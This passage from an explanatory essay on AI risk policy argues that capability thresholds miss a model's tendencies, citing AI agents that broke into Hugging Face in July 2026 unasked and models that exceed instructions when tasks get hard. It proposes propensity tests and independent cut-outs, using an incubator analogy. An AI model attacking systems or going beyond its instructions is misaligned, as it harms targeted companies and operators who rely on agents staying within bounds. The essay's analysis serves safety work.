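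A capability threshold also measures what a model can do and leaves out what it tends to do. Nobody had asked the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to attack the company. One model might be able to carry out such an attack but do so only when instructed, while a slightly weaker model might try it whenever a task became difficult. The first model would rank as more dangerous under the threshold, but the second is riskier for a company that wants to run an agent unattended for a week. That company needs a separate test that counts how often a model exceeds its instructions.

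Developers choose which capabilities to list, and they usually judge their own models against the thresholds. A harm that nobody has named, or that takes very little capability, will not trigger any precautions. If the incubator's temperature sensor slips out of the warm air and reads 25°C, the fixed feedback loop will run the heater at full power, and the baby will overheat as quickly as with the most advanced controller. A separate cut-out that switches the heater off at 38°C would protect the baby with any of the four controllers.
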